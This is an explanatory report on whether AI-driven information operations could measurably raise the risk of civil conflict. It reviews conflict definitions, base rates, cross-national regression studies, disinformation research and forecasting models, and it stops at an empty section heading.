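# Could AI-driven information operations measurably raise the risk of civil conflict?

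## What counts as civil conflict, an information operation and a measurable rise in risk

An information operation is a coordinated and usually covert effort to change what a population believes or does. Governments, parties and armed groups ran such operations with leaflets, radio and fake social media accounts long before generative AI, software that learns from examples to produce text, images, audio or video on request. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, several international organisations have warned that cheap machine-made propaganda could push unstable countries into violence, perhaps even civil war.

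In *Artificial Intelligence-Powered Disinformation and Conflict*, a policy brief for the United Nations University, Fournier-Tombs, Brubaker and Albrecht (2023) argued that disinformation on social media had fuelled political conflicts across Sub-Saharan Africa and that generative AI had made it more aggressive. They wrote that false content now spreads faster and reaches even people without internet access. They recommended more money for fact-checking and digital literacy programmes. In the university's summary of the brief, they identify no conflict started by AI-made content and give no estimate of the added risk, which is unsurprising since the brief appeared less than a year after ChatGPT.

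Experts surveyed for the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024* (2024) ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the following two years. The Forum feared that false content would undermine newly elected governments and that the resulting unrest could range very widely, from "violent protests and hate crimes to civil confrontation and terrorism". The ranking rests on opinion, since the International Institute for Sustainable Development reported that it came from a survey of 1,490 experts in business, government, academia and elsewhere about the risks they perceived. Such perceptions change over time. When respondents to the *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) chose the top risk for that year, misinformation and disinformation came fifth, with 7% of the choices, and armed conflict involving states came second, with 14%. The two rankings cover different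 time spans, so they are only roughly comparable.

People who work in war zones have voiced similar fears. Iyer (2024), in *Assessing AI and the Future of Armed Conflict*, summarised a report for which the human rights organisation WITNESS consulted aid groups and diplomats. WITNESS expected advances in AI-made sound and video to affect global security within two to three years, a period that includes the present. It also found that malicious uses were still limited, and that cruder methods, such as putting real material in a false context, were still the main way to produce falsehoods at scale. Iyer's examples come from Ukraine, Gaza, Sudan and the exchange of attacks between Iran and Israel. The fighting had already begun in all of these places, so the examples could show at most that AI-made content makes a war worse or longer, not that it starts one.

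### Civil conflict and its onset

The usual definition of civil conflict comes from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a research project at Uppsala University in Sweden that records organised violence worldwide. A civil conflict is fighting within a state, between the government and an organised armed group, that causes at least 25 battle deaths in a calendar year. If it causes at least 1,000 in a year, it is a civil war. The two sides must also have stated incompatible positions on who governs the country or on the status of some part of it, and the armed group must have announced a name for itself. UCDP leaves out what it calls "spontaneous violence".

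UCDP counts civilians who die in crossfire or under bombardment as battle deaths, but puts civilians whom an army or a named armed group kills deliberately in a separate category, one-sided violence. Singer and Small, whose work underlies the Correlates of War dataset, set a threshold of 1,000 deaths among troops in combat within twelve months and required both sides to have armed forces able to fight. A rebellion that kills 300 people in a year is therefore a civil conflict under UCDP's rules but not a war under Singer and Small's.

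Onset is the start of a conflict, incidence is the number of conflicts under way at a given time, and intensity is how deadly they are. These measures are easy to confuse. According to Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026), 65 conflicts involving at least one state were active in 2025, the most since the records began in 1946, and 13 of them were wars. That record measures incidence, so its coincidence with the spread of generative AI doesn't show that more civil conflicts are starting. Eight of the 65 were conflicts between states, up from two in 2023, and one of these, Russia's war against Ukraine, accounted for about 62% of the world's battle deaths. In Sudan, the massacres at El Fasher helped push deaths from one-sided violence to their highest level since 1994, but they didn't count as a new onset because the present war there began in 2023.

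The 65 conflicts were also concentrated in only 35 countries, according to *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026). This affects what can count as an onset. The *UCDP Onset Dataset Codebook* (Öberg, Dale and Yilmaz, 2024) describes three versions of the data on conflicts inside states. Two of them count a second rebellion in a country already in conflict as a new onset. The third is stricter and leaves it out, because it treats a country with a conflict under way as not at risk of another. An analyst who picks the stricter version drops many of the fragile countries that the warnings are about.

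Revived conflicts pose a similar problem. If rebels last fought in 2020 and resume in 2024, a researcher who requires a gap of more than three years records an onset, and one who requires more than five does not.

The *UCDP/PRIO Armed Conflict Dataset Codebook* (Pettersson 2026) applies its threshold of 25 battle deaths separately to each calendar year and each pair of opponents. Thirty deaths between June and September therefore count as a conflict, but thirty spread from November to February do not if neither calendar year reaches 25. Forty deaths also fall short if a government is fighting two rebel groups and each fight kills 20. In the conflict over Eritrea, the first battle deaths came in September 1961, but three years went by before any single year reached the threshold. The effect of an information operation that helped to start a rebellion might therefore appear in the data years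 late, or never.

Riots and hate crimes fall outside this definition, however many people they kill. In an invented case, a fabricated recording of a cleric calling for murder sets off four days of rioting, and crowds from two communities kill 40 people. The toll is well past 25, and the crowds' weapons qualify, since UCDP counts even sticks and stones as arms. But this is not an onset, because the government is not one of the sides, nobody has announced an organisation, and nobody has made a demand about government or territory. With evidence of planning, or of a clear pattern of connected attacks, UCDP could record a "non-state conflict", which is one between two organised groups, neither of them a government.

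If the crowds had turned on the state and demanded that the president resign, the deaths would belong to another category, which Svensson, Schaftenaar and Allansson (2022) created in *Violent Political Protest* for informally organised civilians who challenge a government. Such protests often occur alongside armed conflict and arise partly under the same conditions, but Uppsala University's *New data on violent political protest in UCDP* (2022) cautions against viewing them as escalation. The invented riot would lead to an onset only if some of the people involved later formed a named group with a political demand, and fighting between that group and the state killed 25 people in a year. Until then it is low-level violence, a term that covers riots, lynchings, hate crimes and lone attacks and refers to their lack of military organisation, not their severity.

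### What AI contributes to an operation

Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads on purpose. Many information operations depend on it, but an operation can also use true material, for instance by promoting a real video of a police killing to people likely to take revenge.

The share of the work done by AI can vary widely. At the low end, a human propagandist uses a chatbot to write, translate or illustrate posts and decides everything else, which saves money and removes spelling mistakes. A more ambitious operator lets software run false personas, which are accounts with invented names, biographies and opinions that post and reply according to a central plan. AI swarms go further. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for groups of collaborating AI agents that imitate human social behaviour, and calls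 their ultimate impact "not predetermined".

*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which applies the idea of AI swarms to Africa, defines them more strictly. The agents must keep partly persistent identities or roles, act on shared information, adapt to the responses they get, and pursue a common aim with some autonomy. A botnet (a network of automated accounts) does not qualify by itself, nor does a person who manages many accounts with a chatbot's help. The capabilities a swarm needs, such as memory and adaptive planning, are already emerging, but there is no proof yet that fully autonomous swarms are widely used.

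These differences limit what any one study can show. An experiment in which volunteers read a single AI-written article tests a modest form of information operation. It gives little idea of what a few hundred fake accounts posing as neighbours could achieve over six months in a town that is already frightened.

### The chain from message to war

For an AI-driven operation to start a civil conflict, a good deal has to happen in order:

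1. Someone uses AI to make content.
2. The content reaches people whose behaviour matters.
3. It changes what they believe, or what they expect others to do.
4. Some of them act on it.
5. An armed organisation forms, or an existing one escalates.
6. The state fails to contain it.

Every step requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without AI. If a militia would have spread the same rumour by radio, with the same result, AI has not raised the risk.

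The chance that the whole chain holds is the product of the chances at each link, given that the earlier ones have held. Suppose the content exists and each of the other five links then has an even chance. The product is about 3%. If one of those links instead has a one in ten chance, the product falls to about 0.6%. These figures are invented and describe one campaign; a country that faces hundreds of campaigns runs a larger total risk. The chance can also be higher where rebels are already armed and waiting, because the fifth link then requires very little and a message may need to reach only a few commanders.

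The last link also varies with the outcome in question. Pettersson notes that the 1998 Omagh bombing in Northern Ireland was enough by itself to exceed the minimum for an armed conflict. A conflict can cross that lower threshold if the state fails for one afternoon, but it generally reaches 1,000 battle deaths in a year only if the state keeps failing.

No single kind of evidence covers all six links. Persuasion experiments test the third and occasionally the fourth, but they assume the message reaches people, because the researchers deliver it themselves. Reports on operations that investigators have uncovered document the first link well but the second only in part. Studies of radio and social media can follow a message from its audience to violent acts, though the acts are often riots or hate crimes. Country statistics cover the end of the chain, showing where armed groups form and states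 lose control, but they usually include no information about what people there had read or heard. A large effect at the third link can occur with no effect at the sixth.

### Risk, and what data can reveal

A base rate is how often an event happens in a group of cases, ignoring what is particular to any one case. If researchers followed 100 countries for 20 years, or 2,000 country-years, and counted 40 conflict onsets, the base rate would be 2% a year. The rate depends heavily on the group chosen. If 30 of those onsets fell within 500 country-years of poor and badly governed states, the rate would be 6% there and about 0.7% everywhere else.

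Suppose AI-driven operations raise the annual risk of conflict onset from 2% to 3%. The absolute increase is one percentage point, or one extra onset per 100 country-years, and the relative increase is 50%. In a very stable country with a base rate of 0.1%, the same relative increase would mean one extra onset per 2,000 country-years. A claim that something "raises the risk by half" is therefore hard to interpret without the base rate.

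Conflict researchers often report odds ratios instead of risk ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and an odds ratio is the odds under one condition divided by the odds under another. If the risk rises from 2% to 3%, the odds rise from 0.0204 to 0.0309, so the odds ratio is about 1.5, almost the same as the risk ratio. The two ratios differ more when events are common. A rise from 50% to 75% multiplies the risk by 1.5 and the odds by 3.

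None of these measures is enough to establish cause. Propagandists tend to pick countries that are already in trouble, so places with a lot of disinformation could have more conflict even if the disinformation did nothing. A natural experiment avoids this problem by using differences in exposure that are close to random. For example, hills might block a radio signal from 200 villages but let it reach 200 others that are otherwise alike. If violence broke out in 8 of the blocked villages and 12 of the others, the rates would be 4% and 6%. The two-percentage-point gap would estimate the broadcast's effect, provided the hills did not influence violence in some other way. With counts this small, chance alone could easily produce the gap.

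Chance can also hide a real rise in risk. If 150 countries each face a 2% annual risk of civil conflict starting, the expected number of onsets is three a year. If every country's risk rose by a tenth, the expected number would be 3.3, but the actual count may vary from one to five between ordinary years. Over time there would be more wars and more deaths, but nobody looking at the annual totals could tell. Recorded onsets can also rise when the risk has not changed, because deaths are better reported or the rule for counting restarted conflicts is different. A measurable rise is one large enough for a feasible study to distinguish from ordinary variation and changes in counting. If a study could have detected large effects but finds no rise, it rules out large effects but not small ones.

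## Country statistics on where civil wars start

Political scientists have long compared countries where civil wars began with countries where none did. The best-known study does not measure propaganda, and its data end in 1999, but it is still relevant to warnings about AI because it shows which countries were at high risk before the technology existed. It also casts doubt on the most obvious way propaganda could lead to war, which is by making people angrier at their government.

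### How a country-year regression works

These studies start from a table with one row for each country in each year. Bolivia in 1973 is one row and Bolivia in 1974 is the next. One column holds a 1 if a civil war began that year and a 0 if not. The other columns hold traits of the country, such as its income per person and its population. Researchers then fit an equation, called a logistic regression:

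ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability that a war starts in that country-year, the x's are the traits, and the b's are coefficients. A computer picks the coefficients that best fit the record, so that p tends to be higher in country-years when wars started than in the rest. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, so raising e to the power of a coefficient gives the odds ratio for a one-unit rise in that trait, with the others unchanged.

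The equation adjusts only for the traits the researcher put in the table. If an omitted trait affects both income and war, the coefficient on income will include part of its effect. Most traits also change little from year to year, so fifty rows for Bolivia contain much less information than one row for each of fifty countries.

### Poverty, instability and terrain

*Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (Fearon and Laitin, 2003) covers 1945 to 1999 and the 161 countries that had at least half a million people in 1990. Fearon and Laitin counted a conflict as a civil war if it was between a state and an organised group that wanted to take over the government, take power in a region or force a change of policy. The conflict also had to kill at least 1,000 people in total, at least 100 a year on average and at least 100 on each side. A rebellion that killed 200 people a year for a decade would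 qualify, but UCDP would not count it as a war because UCDP requires 1,000 battle deaths in a single year.

Fearon and Laitin found 127 such wars in 6,610 country-years, a base rate of 1.92 per 100 country-years. Thirteen were wars against colonial empires. They left these out of their main analysis because comparable data on empires were poor, then added them back as a check. The main estimates below are based on 6,327 country-years. The ten-year estimates are for a country in the middle of the range on the other traits.

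| Trait | Comparison | Estimated risk of a civil war starting |
|---|---|---|
| Income per person (1985 dollars) | $573, $1,995 and $9,505 (10th, 50th and 90th percentiles) | 18%, 11% and 1% over a decade |
| New state | First two years of independence, against later years | 5.25 times the annual odds |
| Political instability | A large change in the type of regime in the past three years, against none | 67% higher annual odds |
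| Mixed regime | Partly democratic and partly autocratic, against fully autocratic | 68% higher annual odds |
| Population | 56.3 million, against 1.4 million | 16.4% against 6.4% over a decade |
| Terrain | About half mountainous, against no mountains | 13.2% against 6.5% over a decade |
| Oil | At least a third of export revenue from fossil fuels, against less | 21% against 10% over a decade |

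If a full autocracy has a 10% chance of war over a decade, about the figure for a median country, an otherwise identical mixed regime has a chance of about 16%. The autocracy's chance of peace in a single year is the tenth root of 0.90, or 0.9895, which gives an annual risk of about 1.05% and odds of 0.0106. Multiplying those odds by 1.68, the estimate for a mixed regime, gives 0.0178, or an annual probability of about 1.75%. The mixed regime's chance of ten peaceful years is then 0.9825 to the tenth power, or roughly 0.84. This calculation assumes that the risk is equal every year and that the regime stays mixed throughout.

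War is still the less likely outcome in nearly all of these comparisons. Even a country at the tenth percentile of income had an 82% chance of going a decade without a new civil war.

Fearon and Laitin explain the pattern by how most of these wars were fought. Small, lightly armed bands worked from rural bases and started out much weaker than the government. Soldiers who knew who the rebels were and where to find them could have destroyed them fairly easily. Rebels therefore survive where the police are corrupt, badly paid or absent, where mountains give cover and where villagers are too frightened to inform on them. On this account, low income is mainly a sign of weak state capacity. It also makes guerrilla life more attractive to young men with no better prospects, and Fearon and Laitin concede that they could not cleanly separate the two explanations. They lean towards state weakness partly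 because the share of young men in the population and male secondary schooling rates predict war less well than income does.

### Why grievance predicts so little

Fearon and Laitin found little evidence for the common view that civil wars break out where ethnic groups are most mixed or where governments treat people worst. Ethnically diverse countries did have more civil wars, but this relationship disappeared after controlling for income. Democracies had no fewer wars than other countries with the same income. Neither state discrimination against minority languages and religions nor income inequality was associated with a higher risk, although the inequality data were poor and covered only 108 countries.

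Fearon and Laitin wrote that ethnic antagonism, nationalism and grievance "often motivate rebels and their supporters", but that such feelings are too common to distinguish the countries that have civil wars. Many countries contain a group with good reason to resent the government, and in most years most of those countries have no civil war.

This counts against the claim that propaganda starts wars by raising grievance. An operation that makes a resentful population more resentful adds to something already common. If Fearon and Laitin are right, what rebels usually lack is a place to hide, weapons, and a government too weak to catch them. A false story about a stolen election supplies none of these directly, though it might help rebels if it split the army or brought down the government.

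The warnings could still be right under Fearon and Laitin's argument, because they estimate that 500 to 2,000 active guerrillas can keep a long and destructive war going. An operation that found and recruited a few hundred people who were already close to violence might therefore matter without changing average opinion, and national measures of grievance would not detect it.

The measures are also indirect. They record election rules, civil liberties, official languages and the distribution of income, but not what people believed. If a fabricated video persuaded half a province that the army had massacred worshippers, grievance there would jump, yet none of these measures would change. The weak results for grievance are therefore evidence against the idea that widespread, long-standing resentment decides where wars begin, but much weaker evidence about the effect of a sudden shock to what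 people believe.

### Opportunity and excluded groups

According to Fearon and Laitin, the economists Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler also found that measures of grievance predicted civil war less well than economic variables did. They first interpreted this as a sign of greed among rebels, and later as a sign of opportunity, meaning that rebellions happen where rebels can find money and recruits. They measured the supply of money by exports of primary commodities, such as crops, minerals and oil, and the supply of recruits by how few young men were in secondary school. The risk of war peaked where these exports came to about 32% of national income. Up to that point, higher exports gave rebels more to loot, and beyond it the government supposedly earned enough to defend itself.

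Fearon and Laitin agreed that rebels need finance but couldn't reproduce the commodity result. Neither the export share nor its square came close to statistical significance in their data. They objected that rebels can't easily sell most crops or metals without controlling ports and distribution networks, whereas diamonds or coca from a small enclave can pay for a war. Missing data may explain some of the disagreement. Collier and Hoeffler began with 79 wars but lost about 34 because poor countries at war often publish no economic statistics. They also dropped the years in which a country was already at war, and 14 of the wars on Fearon and Laitin's list began in such years.

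The two accounts have much the same implication for propaganda. If wars start where rebels have the opportunity to fight, an information operation that changes opinions raises the risk of war only if it also brings rebels money or recruits, or weakens the government's response.

The strongest reply came from research that studied ethnic groups instead of whole countries. *Why Do Ethnic Groups Rebel?* (2010), by Lars-Erik Cederman, Andreas Wimmer and Brian Min, used a dataset that records whether representatives of each politically relevant ethnic group had a share of executive power in each year. Groups shut out of power were more likely to rebel, and the risk was especially high for groups that had recently lost it. National averages can hide this completely, because two countries may be equally diverse even though one includes all its main groups in the cabinet and the other rules through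 a single group.

Standard inequality indexes have the same problem. They compare individuals, so they can give the same score to a country where every ethnic group includes rich and poor and to one where a single group owns nearly everything. In *Horizontal Inequalities and Ethnonationalist Civil War* (2011), Cederman, Nils Weidmann and Kristian Skrede Gleditsch combined maps of where groups live with estimates of local economic output. They found that groups much poorer or much richer than the national average were more likely to fight.

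This work revives grievance as an explanation for civil war, but the grievances it measures have a basis in fact, since the excluded groups had no ministers and the poor regions were poor. Governments may also exclude a group because they already expect it to rebel, in which case the risk of rebellion is partly a cause of exclusion as well as a result. The finding about recent loss of power is the most relevant to propaganda. A coup or purge can remove a group from office within days, which gives anyone who wants that group to take up arms a true story to spread. The studies can't separate the effect of such a story from the effect of the event itself.

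### How well the results hold up

Because civil war has many possible causes, a result may depend on which ones the researcher includes. In 2006, Håvard Hegre and Nicholas Sambanis took 88 variables from earlier studies and tested each in many equations with different combinations of the others. The estimates held up across combinations for low income, slow growth, large populations, recent political instability, partly democratic institutions and rough terrain, which is close to Fearon and Laitin's list. Estimates for measures of ethnic difference held up only for conflicts with fewer deaths.

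In their widely cited 2010 review, *Civil War*, Christopher Blattman and Edward Miguel judged the link between poverty and civil war to be among the most robust findings in the field. They were much less confident about its cause. Poverty could be a sign of weak police, cheap recruits or past wars that had ruined the economy, and adding more variables to the same kind of regression would not show which explanation was right. They urged researchers to use designs that could establish cause.

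Even the link with poverty is less secure than it looks. Jetter, Mahmood and colleagues (2020) illustrate this with data on 175 countries in *Explaining Post-Cold-War Civil Conflict among 17 Billion Models*. Taken alone, income in 1991 strongly predicted whether a country had any civil conflict between 1992 and 2017. A country with 2.7 times the income of another was about 15 percentage points less likely to have one. When they added political rights and infant mortality, the gap shrank to about 6 points, which chance could explain. They admit hand-picking this example. Infant mortality also tracks income so closely (correlation −0.82) that including it is almost like including income twice.

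Their main analysis is more systematic. It uses 34 variables, each of which can be in or out of the equation, so there are a little over 17 billion possible equations (2^34). Every variable starts with an even chance of belonging. An algorithm then searches the possible equations by adding or removing one variable at a time, favouring combinations that predict well. This produces a posterior inclusion probability for each variable, which is the probability that it belongs in the equation given the data. They treat anything below 0.5 as no evidence.

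Past conflict did best overall. With the data divided into five-year periods, the length of time a country had been at peace had an inclusion probability of 1.000 for the onset of civil conflict. Income reached 0.855, its highest score in the study, but fell below 0.5 for the onset of civil war. So the study casts the least doubt on income for the outcome that matters most here, the onset of civil conflict.

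The result for past conflict also has a limit. Jetter and colleagues ran an analysis with one row per country, using only the 141 countries that were not in conflict in 1990. Forty-one of them later had a new conflict, but almost none of the variables for 1991 distinguished these countries from the rest. Only a lack of political rights (0.732) and population size (0.558) passed the threshold, both weakly.

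Past conflict is also a poor explanation for civil war, even where it predicts it well. The conditions that helped cause the last war, such as weak police or an excluded minority, have often survived it, and the fighting leaves behind weapons, commanders and poverty. In a regression that includes past wars, some of the effect of income may therefore be attributed to those wars. A recent war is still useful to a propagandist, though, because the armed organisation may already exist.

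The study's findings on religion need caution. Larger population shares of Muslims and Christians were associated with more onsets of civil conflict, and a larger share of Jews was associated with more civil wars. The average country's population is about 1% Jewish, so the last result must depend on very few countries. Jetter and colleagues leave open whether members of these religions start violence, suffer it or merely live in countries that differ in some other way.

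None of the 34 variables measures how many people the media reach or what the media tell them, so the search through 17 billion models could not have identified either as a cause of civil war.

### Studies that measure media or disinformation

A few studies include a measure of mass media. The best known, *Not by the Sword Alone* (Warren, 2014), compared countries since the Second World War and found that civil wars were less likely to begin where mass media reached more of the population. Warren argued that research on civil war had concentrated on the state's money and soldiers and had overlooked citizens' willing obedience, which governments win partly by talking to them.

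Warren's result may reflect reverse causation, with the threat of war keeping media access low. A government that is losing control of a province is unlikely to build transmitters there, and families who fear a war are unlikely to spend their savings on a television. Using media access from the year before a war helps only a little, since the slide into war may have begun much earlier. Richer countries also have more televisions and better police, so the result is only as convincing as its adjustment for income and state capacity.

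The pattern seems different for newer technology. A 2015 article on Good Authority, a website where political scientists write for the public, reported that every cross-national study up to then had linked new mobile phone networks with substantially more collective violence. It also cited several studies finding that the same technologies often helped governments more than activists. These results might differ from Warren's because a government can usually control a national broadcaster, while a phone network also carries messages between its opponents. Either way, Warren's finding about mass media can't simply be applied to social media.

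Most research on disinformation relies on V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a project in which experts rate countries' politics year by year. The ratings cover how often governments and major parties spread disinformation on social media, at home and abroad, and how often foreign governments target the country with it. They don't cover its subject, how many people saw it, or whether a person or a machine wrote it.

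*Fake news* (Piazza, 2022) used these ratings for more than 150 countries from 2000 to 2017. It found more domestic terrorism in countries where governments and parties spread more disinformation, and political polarisation accounted for part of the link. *The effects of social media on domestic terrorism* (Hunter, Biglaiser and colleagues, 2022) studied up to 151 countries from 2000 to 2019 and found domestic terrorism more likely where a larger share of people used social media.

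Terrorism and civil conflict are different but overlap, because rebel groups already at war carry out many of the attacks that researchers count as terrorism. Lance Hunter has also studied civil conflict directly, in research that again spans more than 150 countries between 2000 and 2019, according to Jagwire, Augusta University's news site. He told the site that social media is dangerous when it increases polarisation. Countries with more users and more time spent online had more civil conflicts, and deadlier ones, but figures for time spent online exist for only 41 countries. The results also concern the incidence and intensity of conflict, not its onset. People caught in a war may go online more often to find out which roads are safe, and that alone would produce some of the correlation.

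Reverse causation is the main problem with all of this work. Suppose a country has a disputed election in 2012. In 2013 its frightened government floods Facebook with lies about the opposition, and in 2014 bombings increase. In the data, disinformation comes a year before the violence and seems to cause it, but the dispute may have caused both. One simple check is whether violence in one year predicts disinformation in the next. If it does, at least part of the link runs from violence to disinformation. If it doesn't, a third factor such as the disputed election could still explain the pattern. Ruling that out takes a natural experiment, like those in the village-level studies of radio.

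Disinformation could plausibly raise polarisation, which then raises terrorism, but people in a divided country are also more willing to believe and share lies about the other side. A statistical test that splits the effect of disinformation into a direct part and a part that passes through polarisation has to assume the order of events and can't establish it.

Early violence may also distort expert ratings, a problem Fearon and Laitin noticed in their own data. It may lead experts to score a democracy as less democratic and an autocracy as less autocratic, which pushes both towards the middle of the scale. Some of the apparent danger of mixed regimes may therefore reflect wars that were already developing. Disinformation ratings could have a similar bias. An expert who knows that conflict broke out in a country in 2014 may remember the lies told there in 2013 more readily than similar lies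 in a country that stayed calm.

An effect on protest should be much easier to find than an effect on war, but the evidence for it is mixed. Ruohonen (2021), in *A Comparative Study of Online Disinformation and Offline Protests*, counted gatherings of at least fifty people against a state or its policies in 125 countries from 2000 to 2019. About a third of the 2,500 country-years had no protests. Across the whole sample, disinformation was associated with protest, but the association depended partly on polarisation and the estimates were imprecise. The results were clearer in 26 countries of the European Economic Area, where disinformation from each of three sources (governments, parties and foreign states) was associated with more protests. But these countries are mostly rich, so their protests are less likely to turn into war; Fearon and Laitin found the richest fifth of the world to be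 practically immune to civil war.

In August 2025, *Online government disinformation, censorship, and civil conflict in authoritarian regimes* (2025) reported that there was still minimal research on how government disinformation and censorship affect civil conflict. The data in the studies by Piazza, Hunter and Ruohonen end in 2019 or earlier, at least three years before ChatGPT's release, so they only cover disinformation from before generative AI spread.

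### Slow traits and a fast cause

Mountainous terrain helps explain where civil wars start but not when, because it doesn't change from year to year. Income does change, but slowly, and the evidence that it explains when wars start is weaker than the evidence that it explains where. When Fearon and Laitin compared each country only with itself over time, the estimate for income shrank by about a quarter and was no longer statistically significant. The estimate held up when they used the logarithm of income, which gives more weight to changes in poor countries.

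Regressions can detect a fast-moving cause if it affects some countries and not others and someone has recorded when. The largest odds ratio in Fearon and Laitin's study is for the first two years of independence, when a new state suddenly loses the support of an imperial army. Fearon and Laitin also report that before 1990, civil wars began in France's former colonies in sub-Saharan Africa at a rate of 0.65 per 100 country-years, against 2.4 in the rest of the region. They attribute the difference to France's readiness to send troops to defend friendly rulers. A similar test for AI-driven operations would need yearly data on how many people they reached in each country.

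Even with such a record, it would be hard to connect a three-month campaign with the start of a war, because datasets give different starting years for some wars. Of the 93 civil wars in the Correlates of War data that fell within Fearon and Laitin's sample, only 53 began in the same year as a war on their list, and 68 began within two years of one.

Generative AI also reached most of the world within a few months, and a comparison between countries in the same year can't detect something that raises the risk in all of them equally. Fearon and Laitin found that new civil wars kept breaking out at about the same rate between 1950 and 1999, even though incomes roughly doubled, which should have made wars rarer. After allowing for the traits in their table, they found that the odds of a new war had risen by about 2% a year. They suggested cheaper small arms, the spread of guerrilla know-how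 and growing inequality between countries as possible causes, but called these conjectures. The spread of transistor radios would fit the dates just as well. If AI were slowly raising the risk of civil conflict everywhere, the effect would probably first appear in this kind of study as another unexplained trend.

The older findings are more useful for showing where an effect would do the most damage. Suppose, for illustration, that AI-driven operations multiplied the annual odds of civil war by 1.5 in every country. In a poor country with an 18% risk per decade, the risk would rise to about 26%, and in a rich country with a 1% risk, to about 1.5%. Nearly all the additional wars would occur in already fragile countries. But the common multiplier is an assumption built into the equation, and the same false story could easily have quite different effects in Norway and in Chad.

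## How well civil war can be forecast

Fearon and Laitin fitted their regression to wars that had already happened. A harder test is an out-of-sample one, in which researchers use a model to predict cases that were not used to fit it, then count the hits and false alarms. If AI-driven operations help to start wars, tracking them should eventually improve forecasts. The improvement would have to be large to be noticeable, because wars that begin in previously peaceful countries are still very hard to predict by any method.

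### Why a real cause may not improve a forecast

In *The perils of policy by p-value*, Ward, Greenhill and Bakke (2010) compared the statistical significance of each variable in two of the most influential statistical models of civil war with its contribution to prediction. One way to measure that contribution is to drop the variable, refit the model and see how much worse its predictions become. They found that significance could be a very misleading guide to how much a variable improves prediction. They warned that without routine out-of-sample tests, the field was unlikely to get far beyond pointing to income per person and population.

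A factor can be clearly associated with civil conflict and still be of little help in predicting it, as an invented example shows. Suppose foreign propaganda campaigns are under way in 5,000 of 10,000 country-years. Civil conflict starts in 125 of those 5,000 and in 75 of the rest, so the rates are 2.5% and 1.5%. If the country-years are independent of one another, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand times. But peace is still the best guess for every country-year. A forecaster who predicted conflict in every country-year with a campaign would be wrong 4,875 times and would miss 75 of the 200 onsets.

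If the same campaigns caused the whole gap, they still started 50 conflicts, a quarter of the total. So a variable that hardly improves a forecast may be an important cause, and if a propaganda measure failed to improve predictions, that would be weak evidence that propaganda is harmless.

Ward, Metternich and colleagues (2013), in *Learning from the Past and Stepping into the Future*, tested Fearon and Laitin's model on the ten years after its data end. They took each country's estimated risk for 1999 and compounded it for every year without a new war as 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the annual risk and N the number of years. Between 2000 and 2009 there were 40 onsets in 1,310 country-years.

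| Estimated probability that triggers a warning | Onsets caught, out of 40 | False alarms, out of 1,270 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 0 |
| 30% | 2 | 29 |
| 10% | 15 | 245 |
| 5% | 24 | 495 |

Both hits in the first row were in Nigeria. Its annual risk was just under 15%, so the accumulated risk passed 50% in the fifth year, 2004, when a conflict began. The accumulated risk was then reset and passed 50% again in 2009, when another conflict began.

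The test is somewhat biased against the model, because it freezes each country's traits at their 1999 values and treats the chance of a war at some point since 2000 as the chance of a war in a single year. This probably explains much of why the model predicted about 81 onsets, twice the real number. But the model also ranked countries poorly. The usual measure of ranking is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random country-year with an onset than to a random one without. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Fearon and Laitin's model scored 0.65 over the decade, and only 0.43 in 2001.

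In a 2012 draft of the same paper, Ward and colleagues gave another reason to insist on prediction. After the Arab Spring, many commentators explained the uprisings by social media, the new element. But unemployment, slow growth, ageing dictators and religious divisions, which researchers had long linked to revolt, were also present. Someone who explains an event afterwards can pick whichever cause seems most interesting, while a forecaster has to choose before knowing the result. The next time a war follows a wave of AI-made videos, commentators will be similarly tempted to explain it by the videos.

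### The Political Instability Task Force

The Political Instability Task Force, a CIA-funded group of academics and contractors, got better results with only four variables. In the group's paper, *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, Goldstone, Bates and colleagues (2010) tried to predict civil wars, genocides and "adverse regime changes", such as a sharp turn from democracy to autocracy or the collapse of central government. For each of 117 onsets between 1955 and 2003, they matched the affected country with three stable countries from the same region and year, and compared all four as they had been two years before the onset.

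The model's four variables were regime type, infant mortality, official discrimination against a minority, and whether at least four neighbouring states had armed conflicts. It correctly classified about 80% of civil war onsets and about 80% of stable cases. With Fearon and Laitin's variables, on nearly the same cases, the figure was about 69% for each.

Regime type was by far the strongest predictor. The risk was highest in partial democracies with factionalism. These countries choose their leaders in competitive elections, but the elections are not fully fair or participation is not fully open, and politics is divided between polarised blocs that refuse to compromise. One example given is Venezuela in the early 2000s. The odds of civil war in these countries were 28.5 times those in full autocracies, although the plausible range was 7 to 118. In partial democracies without factionalism,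 the odds were only 2.7 times those in full autocracies, a difference that chance could explain.

This result is probably the strongest support in the forecasting literature for worries about propaganda, because many information operations try to turn political rivals into irreconcilable enemies. If factionalism causes war, and an operation could create it in a partial democracy that lacked it, the odds of war would rise about tenfold. Both conditions are doubtful. Factionalism here describes how national politicians and their blocs compete, which large numbers of fake posts may not change. It could also be an early stage of the conflict itself. The political scientist James Vreeland objected that the experts who code factionalism take low-level violence into account, so the model is partly using violence to predict violence. Goldstone and colleagues responded by adding separate measures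 of protest and unrest, and the estimates for regime type hardly changed. Those measures account for open violence, but not for a hidden slide towards war that also makes politicians less willing to compromise.

They also tried adding media exposure, literacy, urbanisation, inequality and many other traits from earlier theories, but none was statistically significant once the four variables were in the model. However, media exposure measures people's access to media, not what they heard.

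The task force tested its model out of sample by imagining an analyst in 1994 who ranked every country by risk and then updated the model each year with new data. Of the 21 onsets of instability from 1995 to 2004, 18 occurred in the riskiest fifth of country-years and 14 in the riskiest tenth. But that fifth also contained 233 country-years without an onset, so if each country-year in it counts as a warning, only about 7% of the warnings were correct. According to the task force's own lists, nine of the 21 onsets were regime changes rather than wars.

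How accurate the model looks depends heavily on the sample. By design, a quarter of the country-years in the matched sample preceded instability, and instability followed in 87% of the tenth the model rated riskiest. Among all countries from 1995 to 2004, it followed in about 11% of the riskiest tenth.

### When the predictors change

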